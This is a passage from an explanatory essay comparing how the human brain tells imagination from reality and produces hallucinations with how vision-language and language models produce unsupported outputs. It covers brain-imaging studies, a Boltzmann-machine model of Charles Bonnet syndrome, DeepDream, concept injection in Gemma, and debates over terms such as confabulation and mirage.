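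The second experiment also makes the difference between 25% and 41% weaker evidence for mixing. About 12% of people believed they had seen a grating when they had only imagined one. If 25% believe it from a faint grating alone, then 34% (1 − 0.75 × 0.88) would believe it from one or the other, even if the two signals never combined. With samples of this size, chance could account for the remaining gap between 34% and 41%.

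The vividness ratings are better evidence. On the earlier trials of the first experiment, people in the same-tilt group who went on to answer "real" had an average rating of 2.1. Their average rose by one point when the grating appeared, as it should if the grating added to their imagery. Those who went on to answer "imagined" had a higher average on the earlier trials, 2.5. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the model, in which everyone has the same threshold, because people with stronger imagery should then have answered "real" more often. People with stronger imagery may have learned to use a higher threshold.

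A variable threshold might also explain why Perky found the opposite. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that people in 1910 had little reason to suspect a hidden projector, so they needed a stronger signal to judge something real. As screens became common, the threshold would have fallen. Perky's result may also have been a false positive from a small sample, or her subjects may have experienced the projections as real but reasoned that they must be imaginary. One of them said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". But a threshold that changes with the situation can fit almost any result unless researchers can measure it separately.

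The results don't rule out discounting in movement and speech. A person's own voice can be as loud as someone else's, so the brain can't tell who is speaking from loudness alone. Visual imagery is usually weak enough that the brain may not need to discount it.

### Evidence from brain scans

If people judge imagery and perception by the same kind of strength, activity in the same brain areas should vary with both. Dijkstra and Fleming examined older scans of 35 people who had rated either how vividly they imagined an object or how clearly they saw one. Activity in two frontal areas and the anterior insula varied with both ratings. A classifier trained on one kind of rating could also predict whether the other was high or low, but with only 52% to 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The participants did not have to decide whether an object was real during these scans.

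In a later study led by Nadine Dijkstra, published in *Neuron* in 2025, people in a scanner imagined a grating while looking at noise, then said whether a grating was actually on the screen, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. A grating was there half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples, was higher when people reported a grating, whether it was real or only imagined. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal" and think it sums imagery and perception. The anterior insula then appears to turn it into a yes-or-no decision. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, also describe the finding as a signal in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain regions monitor.

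Scans like these show a correlation, so the fusiform activity might cause people to judge a grating as real, or the judgement might increase the activity. Dijkstra's group plans to test this by stimulating the area. Dijkstra also expects plausibility to affect the decision, since most people wouldn't believe a pink elephant was real, however vividly they imagined it.

Research on memory points to partly different areas. Lavallé and colleagues combined nine imaging studies of 172 healthy people, who had to remember whether they had perceived something or produced it themselves. At a lenient statistical threshold, brain activity differed between the two cases in regions that included part of the cerebellum and the right anterior medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Few regions remained after correction for multiple comparisons, probably because there were so few studies.

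Earlier reviews gave the prefrontal area a central role, but in many of the studies they covered, researchers had chosen in advance to look there. Some of the better evidence for that role comes from an experiment in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved people's reality monitoring. Lavallé and colleagues also analysed 12 studies of *self-monitoring*, the ability to distinguish one's own actions from those of other people. The same part of the cerebellum appeared in both analyses, which tentatively suggests that the two abilities share some mechanism.

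### Confidence in imagined gratings

A person can have a false perception and know that it is false. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some of their sight, usually know that what they see isn't real, and lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether healthy people have similar insight when imagery affects what they see.

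Their two experiments included 213 people in all. Participants looked for faint gratings in noise while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers measured how well people detected gratings with d′, the same measure as in the word-pair task for language models. They measured the tendency to answer "yes" with the *criterion*

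c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of real gratings that a person reports, F is the share of noise-only trials on which the person reports one, and z again converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means a stronger tendency to answer "yes".

If a person reports 80% of the gratings and gives false alarms on 10% of the noise-only trials, d′ is 2.1 and c is 0.22. If imagery raises these rates to 88% and 17%, d′ is still 2.1, but c falls to −0.11. The person reports a grating more often without getting better at telling gratings from noise. In the first experiment, people showed this pattern when they imagined the grating they were looking for. Imagining the perpendicular grating lowered d′ instead, which fits Segal's view that imagery can interfere with vision.

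People's confidence changed along with their answers, as if the imagined signal were ordinary evidence. If they had known on each trial that imagery was making them answer "yes", they should have been less confident in those answers. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming conclude that the error arises in perception rather than in the later decision.

When asked at the end, participants showed some awareness that imagining a grating had affected their answers. But this awareness was unrelated to how well their confidence accounted for the effect on individual trials. A person can therefore know that imagination affects their perception without being able to tell when it is happening.

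### A discriminator in the brain

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) proposes that the brain learns to distinguish real from imagined signals in the same way as a *generative adversarial network*, which is a pair of networks trained together. A generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator rates as real, while the discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones.

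Suppose that a certain pattern occurs with frequency r among real samples and g among generated ones. If the discriminator receives equally many of each, its best estimate is

D = r / (r + g)

A pattern that is nine times as common among real samples as among generated ones gets a score of 0.9. If the generator becomes perfect, every pattern is equally common in both, and the discriminator can only output 0.5.

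In Gershman's proposal, the visual system is the generator, and people experience as real whatever the discriminator accepts. One of his examples is a room with patterned wallpaper. The eyes see sharply only in a small central area, yet the wallpaper seems detailed to the side as well. A person may be just as sure that it continues behind their head, but doesn't experience seeing it there. A theory in which experience depends only on the strength of belief can't explain this difference. Gershman suggests that the brain simulates the edge of vision well enough for the discriminator to accept the result, but doesn't simulate the area behind the head that well.

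A discriminator could use any cue that separates real from imagined signals, including sensory detail and mental effort. The proposal could therefore include both the strength account and the source-monitoring framework, but this flexibility makes it hard to test. Another difficulty is that if the generator learned perfectly, the discriminator would do no better than chance, so people could tell imagination from reality only while the brain's simulations remained imperfect.

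Gershman places the discriminator in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, partly because people with schizophrenia have less activity there during reality monitoring. A later meta-analysis by Lavallé and colleagues found only limited evidence, so that location remains uncertain. Gershman calls his discussion of the psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative", and nobody yet knows how neurons could carry out this kind of training.

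The proposal offers a way to think about delusions by separating producing abnormal content from failing to reject it. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One theory is that familiar faces no longer cause the usual bodily response. Some people with damage to a lower part of the prefrontal cortex also lack this response but don't develop the delusion. In Gershman's terms, their discriminator would still be working.

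### Hallucinations and strong expectations

Other researchers explain hallucinations by how much weight the brain gives its expectations. In their view, perception combines these expectations, or priors, with evidence from the senses, which is why some call it a "controlled hallucination". If a prior is too strong, a person may hear a voice in silence.

The main evidence comes from experiments that use conditioning to induce hallucinations. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) traces the method to work by Ellson in the 1940s. Powers, Mathys and Corlett revived it in 2017. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the current procedure. The experimenter first measures how faint a tone each person can hear. Then, over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the person sees a checkerboard, either with a faint tone or in silence, and presses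 a button to report whether there was a tone, holding it down longer to show greater confidence. Silent trials become more frequent as the experiment goes on.

All participants confidently reported some tones that hadn't occurred, but people with a history of clinically significant hallucinations did this much more often. According to a mathematical model fitted to the answers, these people relied too heavily on their prior beliefs. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) reports that people at high risk of psychosis also have stronger conditioned hallucinations.

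The trouble is that weak evidence can have the same effect as a strong prior. In the simplest Bayesian model, the perceived loudness is

(πₚm + πₛs) / (πₚ + πₛ)

where m is the expected loudness, s is the loudness that the ears register, and πₚ and πₛ are the *precisions* of the two, meaning how reliable the brain takes each to be. Suppose that m is 10 and the room is silent, so s is 0. With πₚ = 1 and πₛ = 4, the perceived loudness is 10/5 = 2. Raising πₚ to 16 gives 160/20 = 8. Leaving πₚ at 1 and lowering πₛ to 0.25 gives 10/1.25, which is also 8.

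*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) treats this second possibility, that the brain gives too little weight to silence, as complementary to strong priors. We can't tell the two apart from the number of false reports alone. They should differ in certainty, since the total precision is 20 in one case and 1.25 in the other, but confidence ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale.

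Studies of speech in noise give more direct evidence against a general strong-priors account. According to *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026), some of these studies suggest that people prone to hallucinations have a general expectation of hearing speech, but are not especially sensitive to expectations that an experimenter creates. Other studies manipulated expectations about words and meaning, and found that these had a stronger influence on people with more psychosis-like traits. The paper suggests that the source of an expectation may matter, because beliefs people already hold may work differently from those they learn in the laboratory. If so, only some of these people's expectations act as strong priors.

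Accounts of reality monitoring can also explain some of the same findings. In a 2016 study that Scientific American describes, people listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those prone to hallucinations more often reported a voice, whether or not there was one. They may have expected a voice more strongly, their inner speech may have been strong enough to cross the threshold, or their forward model may have failed to discount that speech. Likewise, the checkerboard could trigger auditory imagery of the conditioned tone, which the listener takes for real.

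### Why imagination needs monitoring

In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) ask why the brain has to tell perception from imagination at all. Their answer starts with what imagination is for. Someone buying a couch can imagine turning it in different ways to work out whether it will fit through the front door. This only works if the imagined couch behaves like a real one, so the simulation has to use what the brain has learned from seeing and moving objects. But the person must not mistake the simulation for perception and believe the couch is already inside.

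A brain with a complete second copy of its perceptual system could run simulations there and never confuse them with reality, but it would need twice the machinery and would have to duplicate everything it learned. Copying only the current scene into a separate system wouldn't be enough to work out what happens next, just as a photograph of a video game records the state of play but doesn't contain the game's rules.

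Single-neuron recordings and brain scans suggest that people use the perceptual system for both perceiving and imagining. This is efficient, but the same neural activity can then mean either that a couch is present or that the person is imagining one.

The brain could tell imagination from perception if imagination used only part of the perceptual system. Simulating the couch requires its shape but not its colour, so the brain could treat an experience without fine sensory detail as imaginary. However, people sometimes imagine the colour anyway, and some tasks depend on such detail. After food poisoning, for example, imagining the taste precisely helps people avoid similar foods.

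Like detail, mental control provides evidence about the source of an experience but does not settle it. People use control to produce mental images, but some images arise without it, and control also occurs during perception, when people direct their attention to real objects.

Dijkstra and colleagues propose that the brain combines these cues and weights them according to the task. They suggest that the prefrontal circuits that distinguish real signals from noise may also distinguish perception from imagination. Some prefrontal neurons respond the same way to remembered and perceived things, while others respond differently to each, so the prefrontal cortex has at least some of the information it would need to tell them apart.

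## Comparing artificial and biological perception

People use much of the same brain machinery for seeing and imagining, and a neural network uses the same weights whether or not its answer follows the photograph. It is tempting to conclude that people and networks hallucinate in the same way. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Perception is inference with an internal generative model.
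2. Hallucination is the same inference with too little constraint from the senses.
3. Neural networks also combine a learned prior with an input.
4. So when the input constrains a network too little, its errors are hallucinations in the same sense.

The idea that perception is inference goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He held that people imagine the objects that "would have to be there in order to produce the same impression" on the nervous system (quoted in Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024, *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*). In modern terms, the brain uses a model of how scenes produce images to work backwards from an image to the scene that probably caused it.

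The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have popularised the phrase "controlled hallucination" for this view. On their account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses its prediction errors to keep its guesses close to the world. *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (Suzuki, Roseboom, Seth and colleagues, 2017) explains hallucinations as expectations that overwhelm these errors.

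### How generative is vision?

In the 1970s the psychologist James Gibson rejected Helmholtz's view, arguing that the light reaching a moving observer carries enough information for perception to be direct, without inference. A more recent alternative holds that the brain does make inferences, but without a generative model. It infers the properties that matter directly from the image, as a discriminative network does. Peters and colleagues, who include scientists from both the generative and discriminative camps, present each side's interpretation of the same evidence.

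The speed of human recognition seems to favour the discriminative account. People can recognise what is in a picture shown for 50 milliseconds or less before another image covers it. The second image seems to block signals from higher visual areas back to lower ones, which leaves little time to compare predictions with the picture. But experimenters mostly used clear pictures, which easily outweigh a prior, so both accounts predict similar results. People also take longer to recognise difficult pictures. A generative model that improves its guess step by step would explain this, but so would a discriminative network with feedback connections.

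Visual illusions are similarly ambiguous evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. This suggests that general knowledge of the world plays little part in seeing, but the visual system could have its own generative model that such knowledge can't change.

Mental imagery shows that the brain can generate visual content, but not that it has to do so to see. People with *aphantasia*, who report no visual imagery when they try to imagine something, have normal visual experiences. However, people can recognise the shape of an object under a cloth, even when none of its surface is visible. A generative model could do this by working out which object would make the cloth hang that way. In one study that Peters and colleagues cite, a model combining generative and discriminative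 approaches matched people's judgements of draped objects better than models using either approach alone.

The generative account also makes a prediction about brain activity in the dark. If x is an image and y a scene, then for an accurate model

Σₓ p(y | x) p(x) = p(y)

In the shelter, for example, the probability of a cat averages 0.1 over all the photographs, which is the prior. If visual neurons represent p(y | x), their activity without any input should therefore resemble their average activity over ordinary scenes. Recordings from animals show this resemblance, which increases after their eyes first open. Random noise would also produce structured activity in a discriminative network, because it passes through trained connections. Nobody knows whether this activity would match the average as closely.

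Peters and colleagues doubt that any single feature, such as feedback or random sampling, can distinguish discriminative from generative models, because both can have it. One engineer designing a discriminative model and another deriving a network from a generative model could even arrive at identical weights. Peters and colleagues recommend comparing complete models with both behaviour and neural activity, using computer-generated scenes whose contents the experimenter controls. Scenes unlike the models' training data would be especially useful, because the two approaches differ most in how they generalise. Mental imagery would also help if researchers could show that the components it uses also contribute to seeing.

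Perception may begin with a fast discriminative guess, which generative processing refines if the image is ambiguous and there is time. Helmholtz's description would then fit seeing a coat in a dark hallway better than seeing it in daylight.

Networks combine a prior with an input, but this doesn't require a model of how scenes produce images. Even an ordinary classifier does it, by relying on the label frequencies in its training data when the input is weak. The third step of the argument therefore doesn't establish that networks do what brains are claimed to do in the first step. If vision turned out to be mostly discriminative, brains and classifiers would be more alike, but neither would hallucinate by running a generative model without enough input.

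### A network that loses its input

One objection to the claim that hallucination is under-constrained inference is that Bayes' rule describes how to weigh data against a prior but, as Gershman notes, does not explain where abnormal data come from.

Hallucinations are not simply false beliefs that the senses have failed to correct. Charles Bonnet syndrome comes closest to fitting that description, because its main cause is loss of sight. Between 11% and 15% of people with impaired vision have complex hallucinations, such as figures in elaborate costumes, but they usually know that the figures aren't real.

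Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, built a model of the condition from a *deep Boltzmann machine*. This is a relative of Hopfield's network in which the units switch on at random and several layers of hidden units learn to represent the input. A unit i switches on with probability

σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + bᵢ)

where sⱼ is the state of a connected unit, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, bᵢ is the unit's bias and σ turns any number into a probability. One version learned to generate images of squares and triangles, and another learned handwritten digits.

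After training, the experimenters let each unit adjust its bias to maintain its usual level of activity:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + η(pᵢ − aᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the unit's average activity with normal images, aᵢ is its current average and η sets how fast the bias adjusts. Suppose a unit is normally active 20% of the time but only 2% without input. With η = 0.1, its bias rises by 0.018 in the first step, which makes it slightly easier to activate. Real neurons regulate themselves in a similar way over hours or days.

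This adjustment helps when the input is only damaged. When Reichert and colleagues turned 65% of each image's pixels black, the network's activity dropped and a classifier could no longer recognise most of the objects from it. As the biases adjusted, the classifier's accuracy returned almost to its original level.

The same mechanism caused hallucinations when the researchers removed the image altogether. To see what the hidden layers represented, they ran a copy of the network from those layers back down to an image. The result stayed blank for a while, then recognisable shapes and digits appeared abruptly, even though the connections between units had not changed. Similarly, some patients who suddenly lose their sight start hallucinating only after hours or days.

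When the experimenters blanked only the top half of the images, the hallucinations stayed in that half and were mostly small shapes that fitted there. They also showed the network a single picture continuously, which it represented correctly at first before eventually hallucinating other objects. Its total activity had started at or above normal, so the cause was a lack of variety rather than a lack of input. Strengthening the signals from the lower layers made the network represent the real picture again.

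The model shows that losing input, combined with self-regulation, is enough to produce varied, structured hallucinations in a small generative network. It reproduces several known symptoms, but Reichert and colleagues say that the ability to create images without input doesn't necessarily mean the brain has a generative model like theirs. They also predict that patients with small blind areas should tend to see small objects, which doctors could check. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (2026), a review of the syndrome, similarly treats lost input, overexcitable brain areas and faulty prediction as three levels of one explanation.

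But the model is a poor match for a chatbot's mirages, because a vision-language model describes a missing photograph immediately, with no change to its weights. Reichert and colleagues' network initially represented a blank image as blank and hallucinated only after its biases had changed. The remedies are more similar, since continued training on blank images eliminated the network's hallucinations and training on black images stopped Ahmed and colleagues' model from describing such images.

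### DeepDream as a model of hallucination

Suzuki and colleagues wanted to reproduce what hallucinations look like without drugs. They applied DeepDream, which changes an image to strengthen the features a classifier detects in it, to panoramic video of a university campus. Twelve people watched the result in a virtual-reality headset that responded to their head movements. They also watched the original video and filled in a questionnaire about altered states of consciousness after each.

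The altered video scored higher on ten items, including strangeness, vividness and seeing patterns. The experimenters compared the ratings with those of 15 people who had taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in an earlier study. Only overall intensity showed clear evidence of a difference, and it was higher with the drug. Suzuki and colleagues describe the two experiences as broadly similar, but the other items showed no clear evidence of similarity either. The comparison was mostly inconclusive because it included so few people.

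In a second experiment, people held down a button for what they judged to be one, two or four seconds while they watched. The altered video did not change how long they held the button, although people on psychedelic drugs often report distortions of time. Those distortions may therefore depend on other effects of the drugs.

Suzuki and colleagues call the parallel with predictive accounts of hallucination "functional (though not computational)". DeepDream imposes a learned expectation on a picture by changing it, whereas in a hallucination the image on the retina stays the same and the brain's response to it differs. The volunteers saw patterns that were actually in the video, so their experiences were input-driven. *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2021) reports less predictable brain activity during DeepDream viewing, as other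 studies have found with psychedelics. This could also be a normal response to a very strange video.

DeepDream is better suited to studying the content of hallucinations. It produces geometric patterns when it strengthens features from lower layers, and animals or objects when it strengthens those from higher layers. Hallucinations vary in a similar way, so drugs and diseases may affect different levels of the visual system. *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks* (Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman, 2024) combines an image classifier with a generative network to imitate hallucinations with different causes, including neurodegenerative disease, sight loss and psychedelics.

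*Beyond the reducing valve* (Suzuki, 2026) adds a discriminator like the one Gershman proposed. In this scheme, psychedelic patterns appear when the classifier's normally hidden features become visible. The lifelike people and animals that some patients with Parkinson's disease see come from what the generator has learned about realistic images. The discriminator determines whether either kind of hallucination seems real. These are still hypotheses, and Suzuki proposes experiments to test them. Suzuki also cites a large comparison in which networks with very different designs and training goals predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. A network's resemblance to the brain is therefore weak evidence that the two work the same way.

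### Differences that affect the comparison

A person who mistakes a coat for an intruder usually discovers the mistake within seconds, because new light keeps reaching the eyes. A vision-language model that describes a single photograph can attend to its image activations again, but it can't get another view. This limitation depends on how people use the model, since models that process video or search the web receive new evidence while they work.

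People also learn how their movements change what they see, such as how walking around a cup brings its far side into view. Seth and others have proposed that the sense of reality comes from this knowledge. Gershman objects that people who can't move their eyes can still distinguish real things from imagined ones. Suzuki and colleagues' second experiment is also hard to reconcile with the proposal, because people felt less present in the altered video although both videos responded to their movements. A robot could learn how its movements change its input, but a chatbot describing a photograph makes no movements whose effects it could predict.

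Neither the brain nor a language model has a separate system for imagination, but Peters and colleagues cite evidence that the brain's visual areas are tuned differently to seen and imagined features. A language model follows the same steps when it describes a photograph as when it makes up a scene for a story. Its activations can still contain information about the source, as Afendulev and colleagues' cache experiments showed, but this information won't necessarily keep invented details out of a description.

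The greatest difference may be what happens to invented content afterwards. In Reichert and colleagues' network, the lowest layer always held the actual input. The higher layers could fill in a missing contour or represent an absent digit, but they could not overwrite that layer. A language model's text input has no such protection, because the model's own mistakes are added to it alongside the user's words. The closest human equivalent is probably rereading one's own notes and mistaking a guess for a fact, which is an error about the source of a memory or record rather than a failure of perception.

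The last difference is experience. When a person hallucinates, it seems to them that they are seeing or hearing something. None of the experiments on networks tests for experience, and an output's measured dependence on the input would be the same with or without it. If hallucination includes experience, the conclusion that network errors are hallucinations "in the same sense" therefore goes beyond the evidence. If it means only that a prior outweighs weak evidence, the comparison is reasonable for some errors, such as when Whisper transcribes silence as "Thank you". It doesn't fit a chatbot that accurately copies a false date from a document, because in that case the input has too much influence rather than too little.

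### When strong signals look real

Concept injection provides one of the closest parallels between artificial and biological perception. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma listed an injected object as visible more often when the injection was stronger. Dijkstra and Fleming found that people with more vivid imagery were more likely to report a real grating. Both findings would make sense if a signal counted as seen once it passed a threshold.

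But the model could produce these results without making any judgement about reality. As a made-up example, suppose that injecting "dog" with strength α adds 30α to the logit of "dog". The model has to fill in one blank for the object it is shown and another for the injected thought. Without an injection, the logit of "dog" is 8 below that of the leading answer in the first blank and 4 below in the second.

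| Strength α | Added to "dog" | Object seen | Injected thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | another word | another word |
| 0.2 | 6 | another word | dog |
| 0.4 | 12 | dog | dog |

The model in this example first reports the dog as a thought and then also as something it sees, although the only change is how strongly the injection favours one word. This can't be the full explanation for Gemma, because Gemma rarely named the concept when the prompt didn't ask about thoughts. But the gap could differ in size between prompts, so the rise with injection strength is weak evidence for a threshold between seeing and thinking.

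Gemma treated patterns from pictures as seen when they arrived at the positions of the image, so the label may depend on whether a signal arrives where visual information normally does, and not only on its strength. The same question arises for people, because imagery and perception reach the visual cortex by different routes.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues set the strength of the injected states themselves, so they know that strength changed the reports, but those states are artificial. Dijkstra and Fleming studied imagery, which occurs naturally, but could measure its strength only by asking people how vivid it was, and people who think they saw something may remember the imagery as more vivid.

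To show that the mechanism is similar, researchers would have to find an internal signal in each system that determines whether an object counts as seen, then change that signal without changing the object's identity. In people, one candidate is the fusiform activity that Dijkstra's group plans to manipulate. In Gemma, the direction that increased reports of injection isn't a convincing equivalent, because when the experimenters added that direction, the concept stayed in the visual description with one prompt.

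### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit and mirage

Some critics think the word "hallucination" makes the comparison look stronger than it is. Von Csefalvay calls it a category error, because a hallucination is a conscious experience and a language model has neither senses nor experiences. He simply assumes that models have no experiences, and his point about senses is less convincing for a model that receives images or sound. But he is right that the word suggests a fault in something that normally perceives the world. A language model can make ordinary errors without any such fault, since the same weights and code also produce its correct answers.

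He distinguishes two kinds of human hallucination. In one, something such as a drug adds to normal perception, and in the other, the brain fills in what is missing. His example of the second is Anton's syndrome, in which brain damage leaves people blind, but they experience a complete visual world that isn't there. Although he rejects comparisons between such conditions and model behavior, Anton's syndrome is closer to a mirage than Charles Bonnet syndrome is. People with Anton's syndrome typically deny that they are blind, as a model may describe a photograph without mentioning that it never received one.

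*Confabulation* is a common alternative. In neurology, it usually means a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive anyone. The term doesn't suggest false perception, and it fits invented biographies and references fairly well. But von Csefalvay thinks it is no better, because it also describes the error as a symptom of illness. Farquhar and colleagues have given the word a second technical meaning, using it only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Their definition excludes an invented reference that a model gives every time, which the neurological sense would include.

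In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. Unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that ChatGPT's statements, even the true ones, are bullshit in this sense because its purpose is to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.

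One objection is that many developers now also train models to give correct answers, and that the models' activations contain some information about whether an answer is true. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that having this information is different from caring about the truth. The dispute is then mainly about whether a model has aims at all. In any case, a chatbot that copies the right refund period from a document and one that guesses it could be equally indifferent to the truth, so the term can't be used to tell where an answer came from.

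The term *mirage* has the advantage that an experimenter can check whether it applies, since that depends on whether anyone supplied the image. The metaphor is rather unfortunate, because a desert mirage is an input-driven error in which warm air bends real light, and a camera can photograph it. For vision-language models, the word means the opposite, a description of an image that was never supplied.

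### Is everything a language model says a hallucination?

A more radical response is to apply the word to every output. Von Csefalvay doesn't accept the term, but he gives the usual reason for this view when he writes that a model is "always doing the same thing", generating plausible text. A model does compute next-token probabilities the same way for true and false sentences. The claim is a useful warning against the idea that a model switches from looking facts up to making them up, and that engineers only need to find the switch.

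Outputs produced by the same procedure can still differ in how they relate to the input. A camera performs the same steps with its lens cap on or off, but the picture depends on the scene only when the cap is off. Similarly, a model's answer about a banana's colour depends on the input if it changes with that colour, but not if the model always says "yellow". Basu and colleagues found that models used largely different internal components when reading an answer than when recalling it, even though both answers came from the same kind of next-token calculation.

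Von Csefalvay also attributes these errors to the randomness in how a model samples its words. Random sampling causes some errors, but it can't explain the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues studied, which remain when the model always chooses the most probable token.

If every output of a neural network is called a hallucination, people need another word for outputs that the input doesn't support, such as a clause in a summary that isn't in the original contract. Describing human vision as "controlled hallucination" creates the same problem. Someone who sees a tomato and someone who imagines one may both be using an internal model, but only the person who sees it would have a different experience if somebody replaced the tomato with a lemon.
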